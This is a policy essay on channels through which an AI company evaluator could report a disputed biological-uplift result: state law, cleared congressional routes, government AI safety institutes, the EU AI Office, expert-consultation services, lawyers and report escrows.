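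The authority also needs to be able to act on what it learns. The AI Office can now demand access to models and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2026, an expert panel convened by California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended letting officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous system if its developer refuses to act. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel also wanted developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the state to extend its whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Legislators could not introduce bills based on these recommendations before 7 December.

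Feedback helps the employee decide whether to wait or try someone else. An office may have good reasons not to describe an open investigation, but it can still confirm that one exists. From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without names and without details that would endanger the public. The summary would not include incidents that members of the public reported but nobody chose to review.

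### Proposals for a central office

In April 2025, before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold (2025) of LawAI, writing in their own names, recommended in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that California create a secure hotline or office for AI whistleblowers. They thought handling information well might be even more important than protecting the people who bring it. They expected that, by default, there would be no clear chain of command for processing a report, sharing it securely with decision makers and acting on it, so officials might underuse or ignore critical information. They also argued that companies would benefit, because a trained office is less likely to leak trade secrets to competitors.

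SB 53 contains rules for handling reports but doesn't require a specialist office of this kind. AIWI expected the Attorney General to introduce a whistleblower channel under the law. A phone line would be cheap, but it would be harder to staff it with people who can recognise a serious biological result and know which agency to alert.

In June 2024, policy researchers proposed a more ambitious system, loosely based on how security researchers report software flaws. A "finder", such as a developer or an independent researcher, sends evidence of a dangerous capability to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes noteworthy reports to "defenders", meaning agencies and companies that can address the danger, and gives them as much time as possible before the public hears of it. The proposal covers capabilities useful for both attack and defence, which it calls dual-use.

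The researchers wanted developers, agencies and outside experts to agree on common language for reports and a shared way to rank them. They modeled the ranking on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a decision tree from cybersecurity. An analyst answers a few questions, such as whether anyone is already exploiting a flaw and how much harm it could do, and the answers lead to an instruction. In the version that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses, the instructions range from tracking the flaw to acting on it immediately. For the evaluator's report, the questions might be whether the model is already on sale, whether its safeguards hold, and whether an independent expert has confirmed the result.

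Many of the experts the researchers interviewed complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report everything for fear of being punished for staying silent, which would overwhelm the coordinator. They can also lead companies to report nothing for fear that a report falls outside the legal protections. The researchers pointed to the CyberTipline, the US system for reports of child sexual abuse material, as one that already has trouble managing the volume of reports.

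The scheme suits cybersecurity better than biology. In one of its hypothetical cases, a developer finds a hacking capability before release and works with the government to use it to protect critical infrastructure. In the other, an improved open-source tool makes it easier to design pathogens, and the government can only follow progress and develop countermeasures gradually. A coordinator's collection of the industry's most dangerous findings would also be an attractive target for thieves, so the coordinator should probably leave most of the evidence where it is and store pointers to it.

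The proposal also relied on a 2023 executive order that required developers to report some of their test results to the US government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The draft Great American AI Act would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation some of a coordinator's duties.

### When a recipient needs clearance

Any official may read most of what the evaluator has to report, including the date of the decision, the wording of the threshold and her totals. Clearance matters when a law restricts who may have the technical details, because sending them to an unauthorized person can then be a crime, even if that person is honest and wants to help.

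The Espionage Act makes it a crime to wilfully give information relating to the national defence to someone who isn't entitled to receive it. The provision predates the modern classification system and doesn't mention classification, but courts have generally applied it to information the government keeps closely held. It probably doesn't cover the evaluator's own transcripts, since no government has ever held them. It might well cover the answers if the company had run the study jointly with a government laboratory, using classified questions.

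The Atomic Energy Act goes further, restricting "all data" concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is restricted without an official having to classify it first. The US government has long maintained that this covers even what private citizens work out for themselves. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so higher courts never settled the question. Under the government's interpretation, a transcript in which a model designs part of a nuclear weapon could be restricted from the moment the model writes it.

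Export-control law depends on nationality and location instead. The United States restricts the export of some technical information about producing dangerous pathogens, chemical agents and weapons, and showing it to a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export. Published information is generally exempt, but the evaluator's transcripts are unpublished. If they contain controlled information, she might need a licence to send them to the EU AI Office or UK AISI, and a clearance doesn't replace that licence. She could send either body her account of the decision with much less risk.

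A clearance means the government has investigated someone's background, including their finances and foreign contacts, and judged them eligible for secrets up to a certain level. The person also signs a nondisclosure agreement and can be prosecuted for breaking it. To lawfully receive a particular classified document, they must also have a need to know and use an approved system rather than an ordinary email account.

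A security clearance doesn't mean that the holder understands biology, has any power over the company or wants to hear bad news. It doesn't guarantee secrecy either. Jack Teixeira, a member of the US Air National Guard with a top secret clearance, posted classified documents in an online chat group, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024. Clearance in one country also doesn't entitle someone to another country's secrets, because the two governments have to agree to share them.

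### The timed route to Congress

US intelligence agencies have had to solve a similar problem, since their employees may discover wrongdoing they can't lawfully describe to most people. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives those employees a way to report it to Congress through a process with deadlines. AI company staff generally can't use the Act because it covers only intelligence employees and contractors, but it is the best-tested example of a channel to cleared recipients.

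An employee with an "urgent concern" takes it to an inspector general, an official who investigates the agencies from within the government. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the complaint was made to the inspector general for the whole intelligence community, the Director of National Intelligence forwards it instead, under the same deadline. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, the employee can approach the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head or the Director and follow their directions on how to do it securely.

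On 12 August 2019, an intelligence officer used this route to report that President Trump had sought Ukraine's help in the 2020 election. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it on 26 August to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence. Maguire should have forwarded it by 2 September, but he consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead. Justice Department lawyers concluded that he didn't have to forward the complaint because it wasn't about an intelligence activity that the director supervised, and so wasn't an "urgent concern" under the Act.

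The channel failed because someone other than the inspector general could revisit what counted. The evaluator's company could do much the same by deciding that her result doesn't meet the definition of a reportable incident.

Two precautions helped. On 9 September Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, without disclosing its contents. The committees demanded the complaint, the press took up the story, and lawmakers read it on 25 September. The officer had also put the main account in a letter he believed was unclassified and the classified material in a separate appendix, so the committee could publish a lightly redacted version on 26 September.

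A complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, took much longer. An intelligence employee filed it on 21 May 2025, and it reached congressional leaders in February 2026, after Gabbard gave the final approval to share it. It alleged that someone had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* attributes the delay to disputes over classification, a government shutdown and changes of leadership.

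The employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, accused Tulsi Gabbard's office of failing to explain how he could send the classified complaint to Congress securely, according to Mediaite's *Tulsi Gabbard Accused of Stonewalling Classified Whistleblower Complaint*. Bakaj hadn't been allowed to read the complaint. Gabbard's office said it had provided guidance and called the complaint baseless.

The complaint may not have deserved urgent treatment. The inspector general's office closed it in June 2025, and the next inspector general, Christopher Fox, wrote that he probably wouldn't have considered it an urgent concern. The Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee thought it wasn't credible. But lawmakers couldn't judge that for themselves until they had read the complaint, and eight months is a long time to wait for instructions on how to deliver it. The inspector general eventually took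 it to Congress by hand, and lawmakers returned it after reading it.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made viruses based on H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Both teams wrote papers describing the mutations. In December, a US government biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government would give the details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

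Nobody had built a system for sharing the full papers only with approved readers. Officials would have had to decide who would hold the papers, who qualified to read them, and what would happen to a reader who passed them on. The people with the best claims to read them worked all over the world, because laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks wanted to know which mutations to watch for. Many had no reason to hold an American security clearance and could not have obtained one.

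The law made restricted sharing harder. Since 1985, US policy had been to classify fundamental research if national security required it and otherwise leave it unrestricted, but these officials wanted something in between. Once the authors withheld the methods from publication, export controls could apply to sending the methods abroad. People might also be able to obtain government copies through freedom-of-information requests. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*.

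Secrecy was also late. Reviewers and colleagues had read the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011.

Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because limited sharing would be difficult in practice. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

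The missing system was one reason for the reversal. Another was that the revised papers and new data persuaded some members of the board that the viruses were less dangerous than they had thought and that the mutations would help with surveillance. But officials had promised, before they knew whether they could, to share the methods with those who needed them. When they found they couldn't, they had to choose between publishing everything and withholding the methods even from those people.

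The evaluator's problem is easier in one way, because she wants a handful of people to check a result rather than thousands of laboratories to use it. But a coordinator who tried to warn every vaccine maker and DNA supplier about what her model could do would face much the same difficulties as the officials in 2012. She would need to arrange the licences and decide who could read the reports before the first one arrived.

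### Whether cleared channels bury warnings

Critics of cleared channels can point to both intelligence complaints. Officials who had political reasons to dislike a complaint, or were its subject, controlled its progress and could cite security to justify delays. A government that has praised an AI company, or bought its products, might be equally slow to accept a report that the company released a dangerous model. Frustrated colleagues in a cleared office are also less free to tell a reporter than those in an ordinary office, because they could go to prison for it.

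Executive Order 13526 (2009) lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and forbids them to classify anything to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. So sending the manager's note to a cleared official doesn't make the company's own copy classified. But officials could classify their own analysis of the note, and few outsiders would be able to complain that they had done so for a bad reason.

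Cleared channels also exclude many of the people who would understand the evidence. Much of the expertise on AI evaluations is in companies, universities and nonprofits, and a large share of the researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, who usually can't get an American clearance. Even for a citizen, the background investigation can take months. The evaluator probably has no clearance either, so the reviewers might be unable to tell her what they concluded about her study.

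The objection is strong if the channel treats the whole report as being as sensitive as its most dangerous page, but much weaker if the office separates the file, as the officer did in 2019. An uncleared statistician can check whether the comparison group was fair, and an uncleared lawyer can compare the decision with the framework. Only the supervised reading of the 14 plans would need cleared biologists. If the biologists found that nine of the plans would have failed, they could probably say so publicly without helping anyone do harm.

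Deadlines matter more than clearance in preventing reports from being suppressed, provided that the people who enforce them don't answer to the person or company under scrutiny. An AI channel could follow the example of Atkinson's letter and require the office to tell an outside overseer, after perhaps 14 days, that it has an unresolved report about a named company. The notice would contain no biological details, but it would reveal that someone inside the company had made a report. That could start a search for that person, so the overseer should keep the notice confidential at first.

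The case is harder when the channel works properly and the cleared reviewers agree with the evaluator's manager. If their reasons are classified, she will receive a short reply saying that they have considered her concern and don't intend to act, which is the same reply she would get if nobody had read her report.

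## Government AI safety institutes as recipients

A government safety institute may be able to check the evaluator's result itself, which could make its reply more useful. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both test advanced models, sometimes before release. If one of them already has the model from her study, she can tell it what to test without sending the transcripts. But both institutes rely on developers to provide models voluntarily, and neither can order a company to withdraw one.

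By November 2026, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the bills about it in Congress use the old name.

### What the institutes can test

In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards, the same kind the evaluator used in her own study. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and specialists from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI could therefore probably find someone with both the clearance and the training to read a dangerous plan, which a state attorney general's office would struggle to do.

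UK AISI is much larger than CAISI, with almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test didn't show whether the model could break into a well-protected one.

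UK AISI has also run studies similar to the evaluator's. In research it published in December 2025, people without expertise who had AI models and the internet were nearly five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory as those with the internet alone. The institute's staff would immediately understand a one-page summary of an uplift study and know what to ask next.

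### Rerunning the disputed test

Suppose UK AISI has the company's model with its safeguards off. The evaluator could send her account of the decision and add a request:

> "Please test whether your copy of the model, with the safeguards off, helps novices plan this type of task. We ran such a study in February, and I think the result should have changed the release decision."

The staff would first check that they have the right version of the model. Two or three specialists could then give the model the task and judge its answers, which might take days. If the answers looked workable, the institute could write its own task of the same kind, randomly assign novices to use either the model or the internet, and have graders mark the novices' plans without knowing which they had used. Recruiting people and getting ethical approval could take months. Customers would be using the model in the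 meantime, so the quick check may matter more than the full study.

The full study also needs enough participants. Suppose the true success rates are the ones in the invented example, 70% with the model and 15% without it. A rerun with ten people in each group would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (a p-value below 0.05, using Fisher's exact test) nearly half the time. The company could then say that the institute had failed to replicate her result, even though the two studies were compatible.

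If the institute reruns the employee's test with a different task and finds the same capability, it has its own evidence and doesn't need to quote her. That would also weaken her manager's best objection, that her task was a poor proxy for the danger.

All of this requires the institute to have the model. The agreements cover only the developers that sign them, and a company might keep its most capable model for internal use and never submit it.

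The institute might have a different version of the model from the one the evaluator tested, perhaps one that refuses far more requests, like the updated GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI sent to SecureBio. An institute with only that version would find nothing wrong and might wrongly reassure everyone. The evaluator should therefore give the internal name and date of the version she tested, and say whether the testers had trained it further or given it extra software.

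Without the original test materials, the institute may have to write its own task. If the result is weak, it can't tell whether the model is less dangerous than the employee thinks or the new task was harder. Asking the company for the original instructions and grading key could expose her, and so could rerunning the test if the company hosts the model and can see the institute's queries. Institute staff could hide the test among a dozen other biological tasks, though this would take longer.

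A rerun also tests only the model. To find out whether her manager followed the company's framework, someone has to read the release approval and the related messages, and neither institute can demand them.

### The price of voluntary access

An institute that acts on a tip may annoy the company it relies on for access to models. The company could then shorten testing periods or stop supplying versions without safeguards. Staff might reasonably worry that pursuing one employee's complaint would end their access to all later models, so they might raise the matter politely with the company and accept its first answer.

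Personal ties make this a little worse. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. Much of the institutes' competence comes from experience like his, but an employee may wonder whether the person reading her report used to work with her manager.

Developers, too, would lose something by withdrawing. OpenAI has publicly asked for CAISI to get more resources. According to Transformer, OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. A company that shows customers an institute's findings would find it awkward to explain why the tests had stopped. However, those findings were fixable flaws, and a finding that the model shouldn't be on sale at all would strain the relationship far more.

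Even if the institute confirms her result, it can't stop the release. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. UK AISI also lacks regulatory powers, though it seems to have more influence over its own government. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

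The US government has other ways to get a model withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock describes how this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer reports that the tests had little influence on the outcome, which senior officials and business leaders fought over. A government could therefore receive an evaluator's evidence, have the power to act on it, and still act for other reasons.

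### The June 2026 order

Since June 2026 it has been harder to tell who in Washington would use a report to CAISI. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release, which gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The Commerce Department only had to be consulted, through CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

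Under the order, a developer can submit a model for evaluation. If the government designates it a "covered frontier model", the developer gives agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

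Agencies use a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models qualify, and the NSA sets the threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A model that is very good at biology but mediocre at hacking might never qualify. The evaluator therefore can't assume that a federal review looked at anything like her study, even if her company took part in one.

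She may not know whether it did, because the framework is confidential and companies don't have to say they took part. In August the administration also wouldn't say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Some companies do announce their submissions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios in September that OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive", according to CBS News. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has urged the White House to publish the framework.

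The secrecy could affect her legal position. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, even in a voluntary process. If her company told reviewers that no study had shown serious uplift, she could report a suspected violation of law. The case is weaker if the company just didn't mention the study, because concealment is generally a crime only where there is a duty to disclose. The framework might create that duty, but she can't check because she can't read it.

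### Whether an employee can trust CAISI

The White House has also tightened its control over CAISI. In April 2026 it removed the centre's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They also had it take down the announcement of its May agreements. CAISI continued testing models internally.

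By November the centre had still not resumed publishing, and it had no permanent leader because Burns's successor had resigned after a few months. According to an Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, officials at the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. This claim comes from two former government officials who would not give their names, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about it.

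Critics told the AP that political appointees might change or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Both could happen. The White House would learn about a dangerous model sooner and could act on it, but it could also more easily keep the result quiet if it didn't want to act.

An employee has to consider how the administration feels about her company. If the administration favours it, she might fear that nobody will follow up on her report. An Anthropic employee who wants better safeguards on one model might fear that her report will be used to justify a much broader punishment. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in 2026, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the label. Tom's Hardware reported a Cato Institute policy analyst's warning that the order's provisions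 on trusted partners could lead to "weaponization against companies" in conflict with the administration.

CAISI's technical staff could still handle her report properly, and they may well be the most capable readers in the federal government. But she can't choose who else reads it, and if the staff confirm her result, they probably can't publish the confirmation.

The companies' own reports may now go elsewhere too. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that reporting incidents was a national security duty, although UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no penalty for not reporting. If a company reports an incident to that group, the report might not reach CAISI, and CAISI's staff would then know less about the company than an employee might expect.

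### Sending a tip and keeping it out of public records

CAISI's May announcement describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research. That role suits companies submitting models, but employees with complaints about those companies need a separate way to report. No law requires either institute to provide one, acknowledge a report or answer by a deadline. A report sent to a general contact address could reach the staff who negotiate access with the employee's company. Before sending anything, an employee should ask how to deliver a sensitive report and who will open it, which she can do without naming the company.

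In the United States, anyone can then request the institute's records under the Freedom of Information Act, which applies to CAISI as it does to other federal agencies. The Act's privacy exemption would probably protect the evaluator's name, and its commercial exemption would probably protect the training appendix. Another exemption protects confidential sources, but only in records that an agency compiled for law enforcement, and CAISI doesn't enforce any law. The manager's note is harder to classify, and even a summary of it could identify her.

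UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers it. That Act deals with dangerous information more directly than the American one. Section 38 exempts information if releasing it would be likely to endanger anyone's health or safety, which fits the transcripts well. Section 24 exempts information when this is needed to protect national security. Under both sections, officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure. Section 41 exempts information supplied in confidence if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that someone could sue over.

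Even when an exemption allows officials to withhold a report, refusing a request for all employee reports about a named company could confirm that one exists. Officials in both countries can sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that they hold a record, but a junior official handling the request has to realise that this is necessary. The official might also ask the company whether the information is commercially sensitive, which would reveal the report to the company. These mistakes could expose the employee who made the report, but they wouldn't release dangerous instructions if the employee had only pointed to the evidence.

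### What the draft Great American AI Act would change

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license private auditors for AI companies and write rules for their audits, and the department could set minimum standards for safety frameworks. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the centre's authorised funding would rise from about $15 million in 2026 to $100 million a year, and it could pay technical experts above the usual civil service rates. Higher pay could help it hire, because companies recruit from the same small group of people.

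CAISI could refer problems that auditors find to the US Attorney General, who could ask a court under Section 111 for an order and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Bullock finds a gap because a company that hires an auditor and opens its records might not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

The draft doesn't fully solve the access problem either. Section 102 directs CAISI to evaluate models but gives it no power to demand them. To reassure companies, the section would also exempt information that developers provide under it from the Freedom of Information Act, bar CAISI from publishing that information without consent, and bar any government from using it "to regulate an activity" of the developer that the information concerns.

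Suppose CAISI reruns the evaluator's test on a model that the company supplied voluntarily, and confirms her finding. The company could argue that this restriction bars anyone from using the result to regulate the release, because the result depends on information the company provided. CAISI could answer that it produced the result itself. The restriction would be easier to defend if it applied only to what the company hands over and expressly excluded CAISI's own test results.

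The draft wouldn't clearly protect the evaluator's report from Freedom of Information Act requests. Its exemption covers information from a "covered entity", meaning an organisation with a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate advanced AI, and the evaluator is an individual. The draft's confidentiality rules for incident reports don't mention the Act. Congress could fix this by extending the exemption to information from employees.

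More people might also see the report, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports that CAISI gets, including those from the public. Trahan's office presents shared enforcement as a way to avoid making the federal government "a single point of failure". That is an advantage for a report that contains no instructions, because California's attorney general, for example, could act on something the federal government had ignored. But if someone attached transcripts, every state that opted in could end up with a copy.

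The draft would make CAISI somewhat more independent. Officials could not abolish it by reorganising the department, at least until its statutory basis expired after three years. Its director would have a seat in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. CAISI would also be legally required to publish periodic summaries of audit findings, so an instruction to stop publishing altogether would conflict with the statute. But the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the director, and Section 102 sets no fixed term or limits on removal, so the draft would not clearly have prevented Burns's dismissal.

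The centre would still have to promote AI as well as check it. Its listed purposes include speeding up secure innovation and adoption, and measuring national security risks. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving it to the Energy, State or War Department because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth.

A narrower bill, Representative Obernolte's H.R. 9363, might be easier to pass. It would put CAISI in statute with $20 million a year, though Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill would also require a study of moving CAISI out of NIST and giving it more authority. The study may be useful later, but it would give the evaluator no new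 protection now.

### Combining tests and complaints in one office

The EU AI Office already has the authority that the two institutes lack. The Commission can fine a developer, demand documents, and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The office also has a reporting tool, which neither institute is required to provide. EU rules on access to documents protect investigations unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

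The evaluator could therefore ask the AI Office both to obtain the release approval and to test the model. The office might test it more slowly than UK AISI, because a legal right to a model is less immediately useful than a working copy and people who have spent weeks with it. The office also has a small evaluation unit for the number of companies it oversees, and it has to follow formal procedures that a company can challenge.

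There is a good case for having one body both test models and receive reports. Its staff can compare an employee's account with what the company told them and notice if the company left out a study. They can ask questions about biology without arousing suspicion because they routinely ask such questions. Passing the report to another office would create more copies and might lose details that only a specialist would notice.

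One argument against having safety institutes receive employee reports is that it could make companies less candid with them. Companies give the institutes' testers early versions of models and admit weaknesses partly because the testers can't punish them. If the same office investigated complaints, company lawyers would probably want to review everything it received, and testers would learn less. Employees, meanwhile, worry that an office that depends on their employer will protect that relationship.

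Legal power helps with the employee's worry, since the AI Office doesn't need a company's permission to continue. It makes the company's worry worse.

Governments could have one agency receive reports and another enforce the rules, as the US does in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential reporting system for pilots in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which can't suspend licences, took over the system in 1976. It removes identifying details and passes on information about the hazards. The comparison is imperfect because pilots often report their own mistakes, while the evaluator is reporting her employer's and wants someone to investigate that particular company.

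The reverse division would probably be better for her. A regulator or attorney general would receive her report, keep her name to itself and demand the company's records, then ask the institute to run a test without explaining why. If the regulator also requested tests that no employee had prompted, neither the institute's staff nor the company could tell which requests came from complaints. California's Attorney General could try this today, but CAISI would be free to refuse.

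## Independent experts, auditors and lawyers as recipients

The evaluator may want to check that she has interpreted her study correctly, and find out what the law lets her say about it, before she writes to any government office. An outside expert can help with the science and a lawyer with the law, usually without seeing her transcripts. Auditors to whom the company has given access may be able to read the transcripts on its systems, so that no dangerous details have to leave the company.

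Whistleblower laws such as SB 53 mostly protect reports to governments and employers, so what an employee can safely tell an expert, auditor or lawyer depends on her contract, on the company's permission or, with a lawyer, on rules about legal advice.

### Asking an expert without revealing anything

The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a free service for insiders who aren't sure whether something they have seen is a problem. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes a process that would work like this for her:

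1. She writes a question that contains nothing confidential and nothing that points to her or her employer.
2. She submits it through a form that works only over Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. She gets login details and has to check back every day or two, because AIWI stores no address where it could notify her.
3. AIWI's staff help her refine the question, usually in an anonymous call with cameras off, and agree with her on whom to ask.
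4. They approach the experts, who see the question only after accepting confidentiality terms.
5. AIWI passes the answers to her and relays any follow-up questions.
6. She decides what to do next. AIWI can introduce her to a support organisation where she can discuss confidential facts with a lawyer. It deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

In AIWI's example, Tom works at a fictional company that doesn't publish its evaluations. He first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" With AIWI's help, he instead asks when any lab should publish evaluations and what leading labs have done. The new question is more useful and reveals less about his employer.

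The evaluator could go a step further and ask about somebody else's research:

> "In uplift studies like the one UK AISI published in December 2025, what would make a planning task a poor guide to real danger?"

An expert might reply that a plan can satisfy the graders and still require hands-on skill that novices lack, or that graders who know which group wrote a plan tend to favour one group. The employee could then check her own study for both faults without having told anyone that it exists.

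The answer would be an informed opinion about studies of that kind. An expert who hasn't seen her study can't say whether 14 of the novices produced workable plans, and AIWI doesn't guarantee that it can find an expert or that the expert will be right. The service may be most valuable when the expert's answer convinces her that her manager was right, because she then avoids risking her job over a mistake. The service is also slow. Tom's answers took about three weeks, while the evaluator's company released its model nine days after the disputed decision.

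AIWI tells users to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading the question and to ask whether that person could identify the source. This is a good test of confidentiality, but a question that combines two public facts in a new way could give somebody a dangerous idea without revealing anything about a company. Experts are also allowed to use the questions to inform their own publications, provided they don't reveal where the idea came from. AIWI could reduce this risk by asking users to leave out organisms, materials and methods as well as company secrets.

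The experts' promise of confidentiality is a contract, so it doesn't stop a court from demanding what they know. *Launching Third Opinion* states that AIWI has no legal obligation to volunteer submissions to third parties, but that doesn't give AIWI a right to withhold them from a judge. A well-written question reduces this risk because it contains nothing worth demanding.

### What a lawyer can keep secret

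In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of getting legal advice. If an employee consults a lawyer, her employer normally can't make either of them reveal what they said, even if she never hires the lawyer. She can lose the protection by forwarding the advice to a friend, and it doesn't apply if she wants the lawyer's help to commit a crime.

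Privilege covers the conversation but not the underlying facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a client can't refuse to disclose a fact merely because she also told it to her lawyer. Sending an existing document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged either. Under *Fisher v. United States* (1976), if a court could have made the client hand over a document, it can generally make the lawyer do so. If the evaluator emailed forty transcripts to her lawyer, her message would be privileged, but the transcripts probably wouldn't be.

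A lawyer's professional duty of confidentiality is broader than privilege and has its own exceptions. The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer reveal a client's information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. California's narrower exception requires a criminal act. A dangerous model with no known attacker probably falls under neither exception, but the evaluator should ask how her lawyer interprets the rule before she describes the danger.

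An employee can generally tell her own lawyer confidential facts to get advice, and federal trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to a lawyer when she suspects a violation of law. Copying files is riskier, because American courts have disagreed about employees who took company documents to support a claim. They tend to look at how much the employee took and whether she needed it. Attorney-client privilege also doesn't replace a security clearance, so Andrew Bakaj represented an intelligence employee whose complaint he couldn't read.

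To answer most of the employee's legal questions, a lawyer needs the date of the decision, the wording of the threshold and her totals. From these he can work out whether she is a covered employee, whether the company may have broken its own framework, and which office she should write to. The transcripts wouldn't improve this advice, because a lawyer without scientific training can't tell whether the instructions in them would work.

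They would also create another dangerous copy, on email and backup systems that the firm probably set up for contracts and settlements. The firm might then be unable to delete it, because once a lawsuit over her job is likely, those involved generally have to preserve relevant evidence. A lawyer who accepted the transcripts could end up storing them for years.

A lawyer who needs technical help can hire a specialist. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended attorney-client privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand his client's finances, and other courts have since extended it to other specialists. The privilege covers the specialist only if the lawyer needs the help in order to give legal advice, so the evaluator should let her lawyer contact the specialist. AIWI offers its technical experts to established whistleblower support organisations for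 this kind of work. One of them is Whistleblower Aid, which handles classified-information law and takes about half its cases from the technology sector, according to AIWI's profile of the group.

### Holding a report until somebody else comes forward

An insider may be willing to report a problem only if someone else does too. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, former Uber executive Mark MacGann has said he waited many months to disclose evidence because he hoped concerned colleagues would come forward first. An information escrow is meant for such people. A trusted third party holds the report and releases it only when agreed conditions are met, typically when a second person reports the same thing.

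In January 2025, the nonprofit Psst launched an online deposit box called the "safe" for technology and government workers, as TIME reported. A depositor can speak to one of Psst's lawyers immediately, keep the report sealed unless it matches another one, or save a dated record for later without sharing it with anyone.

The depositor's browser encrypts the report before sending it. Psst stores the encrypted report, and only its legal team has the key. The company's name and the area of work stay unencrypted so that the team can look for matches. When two reports match, the lawyers decrypt the reports of depositors who asked to be contacted about a match, and they speak to each person separately. Neither learns who the other is unless they later decide to work together.

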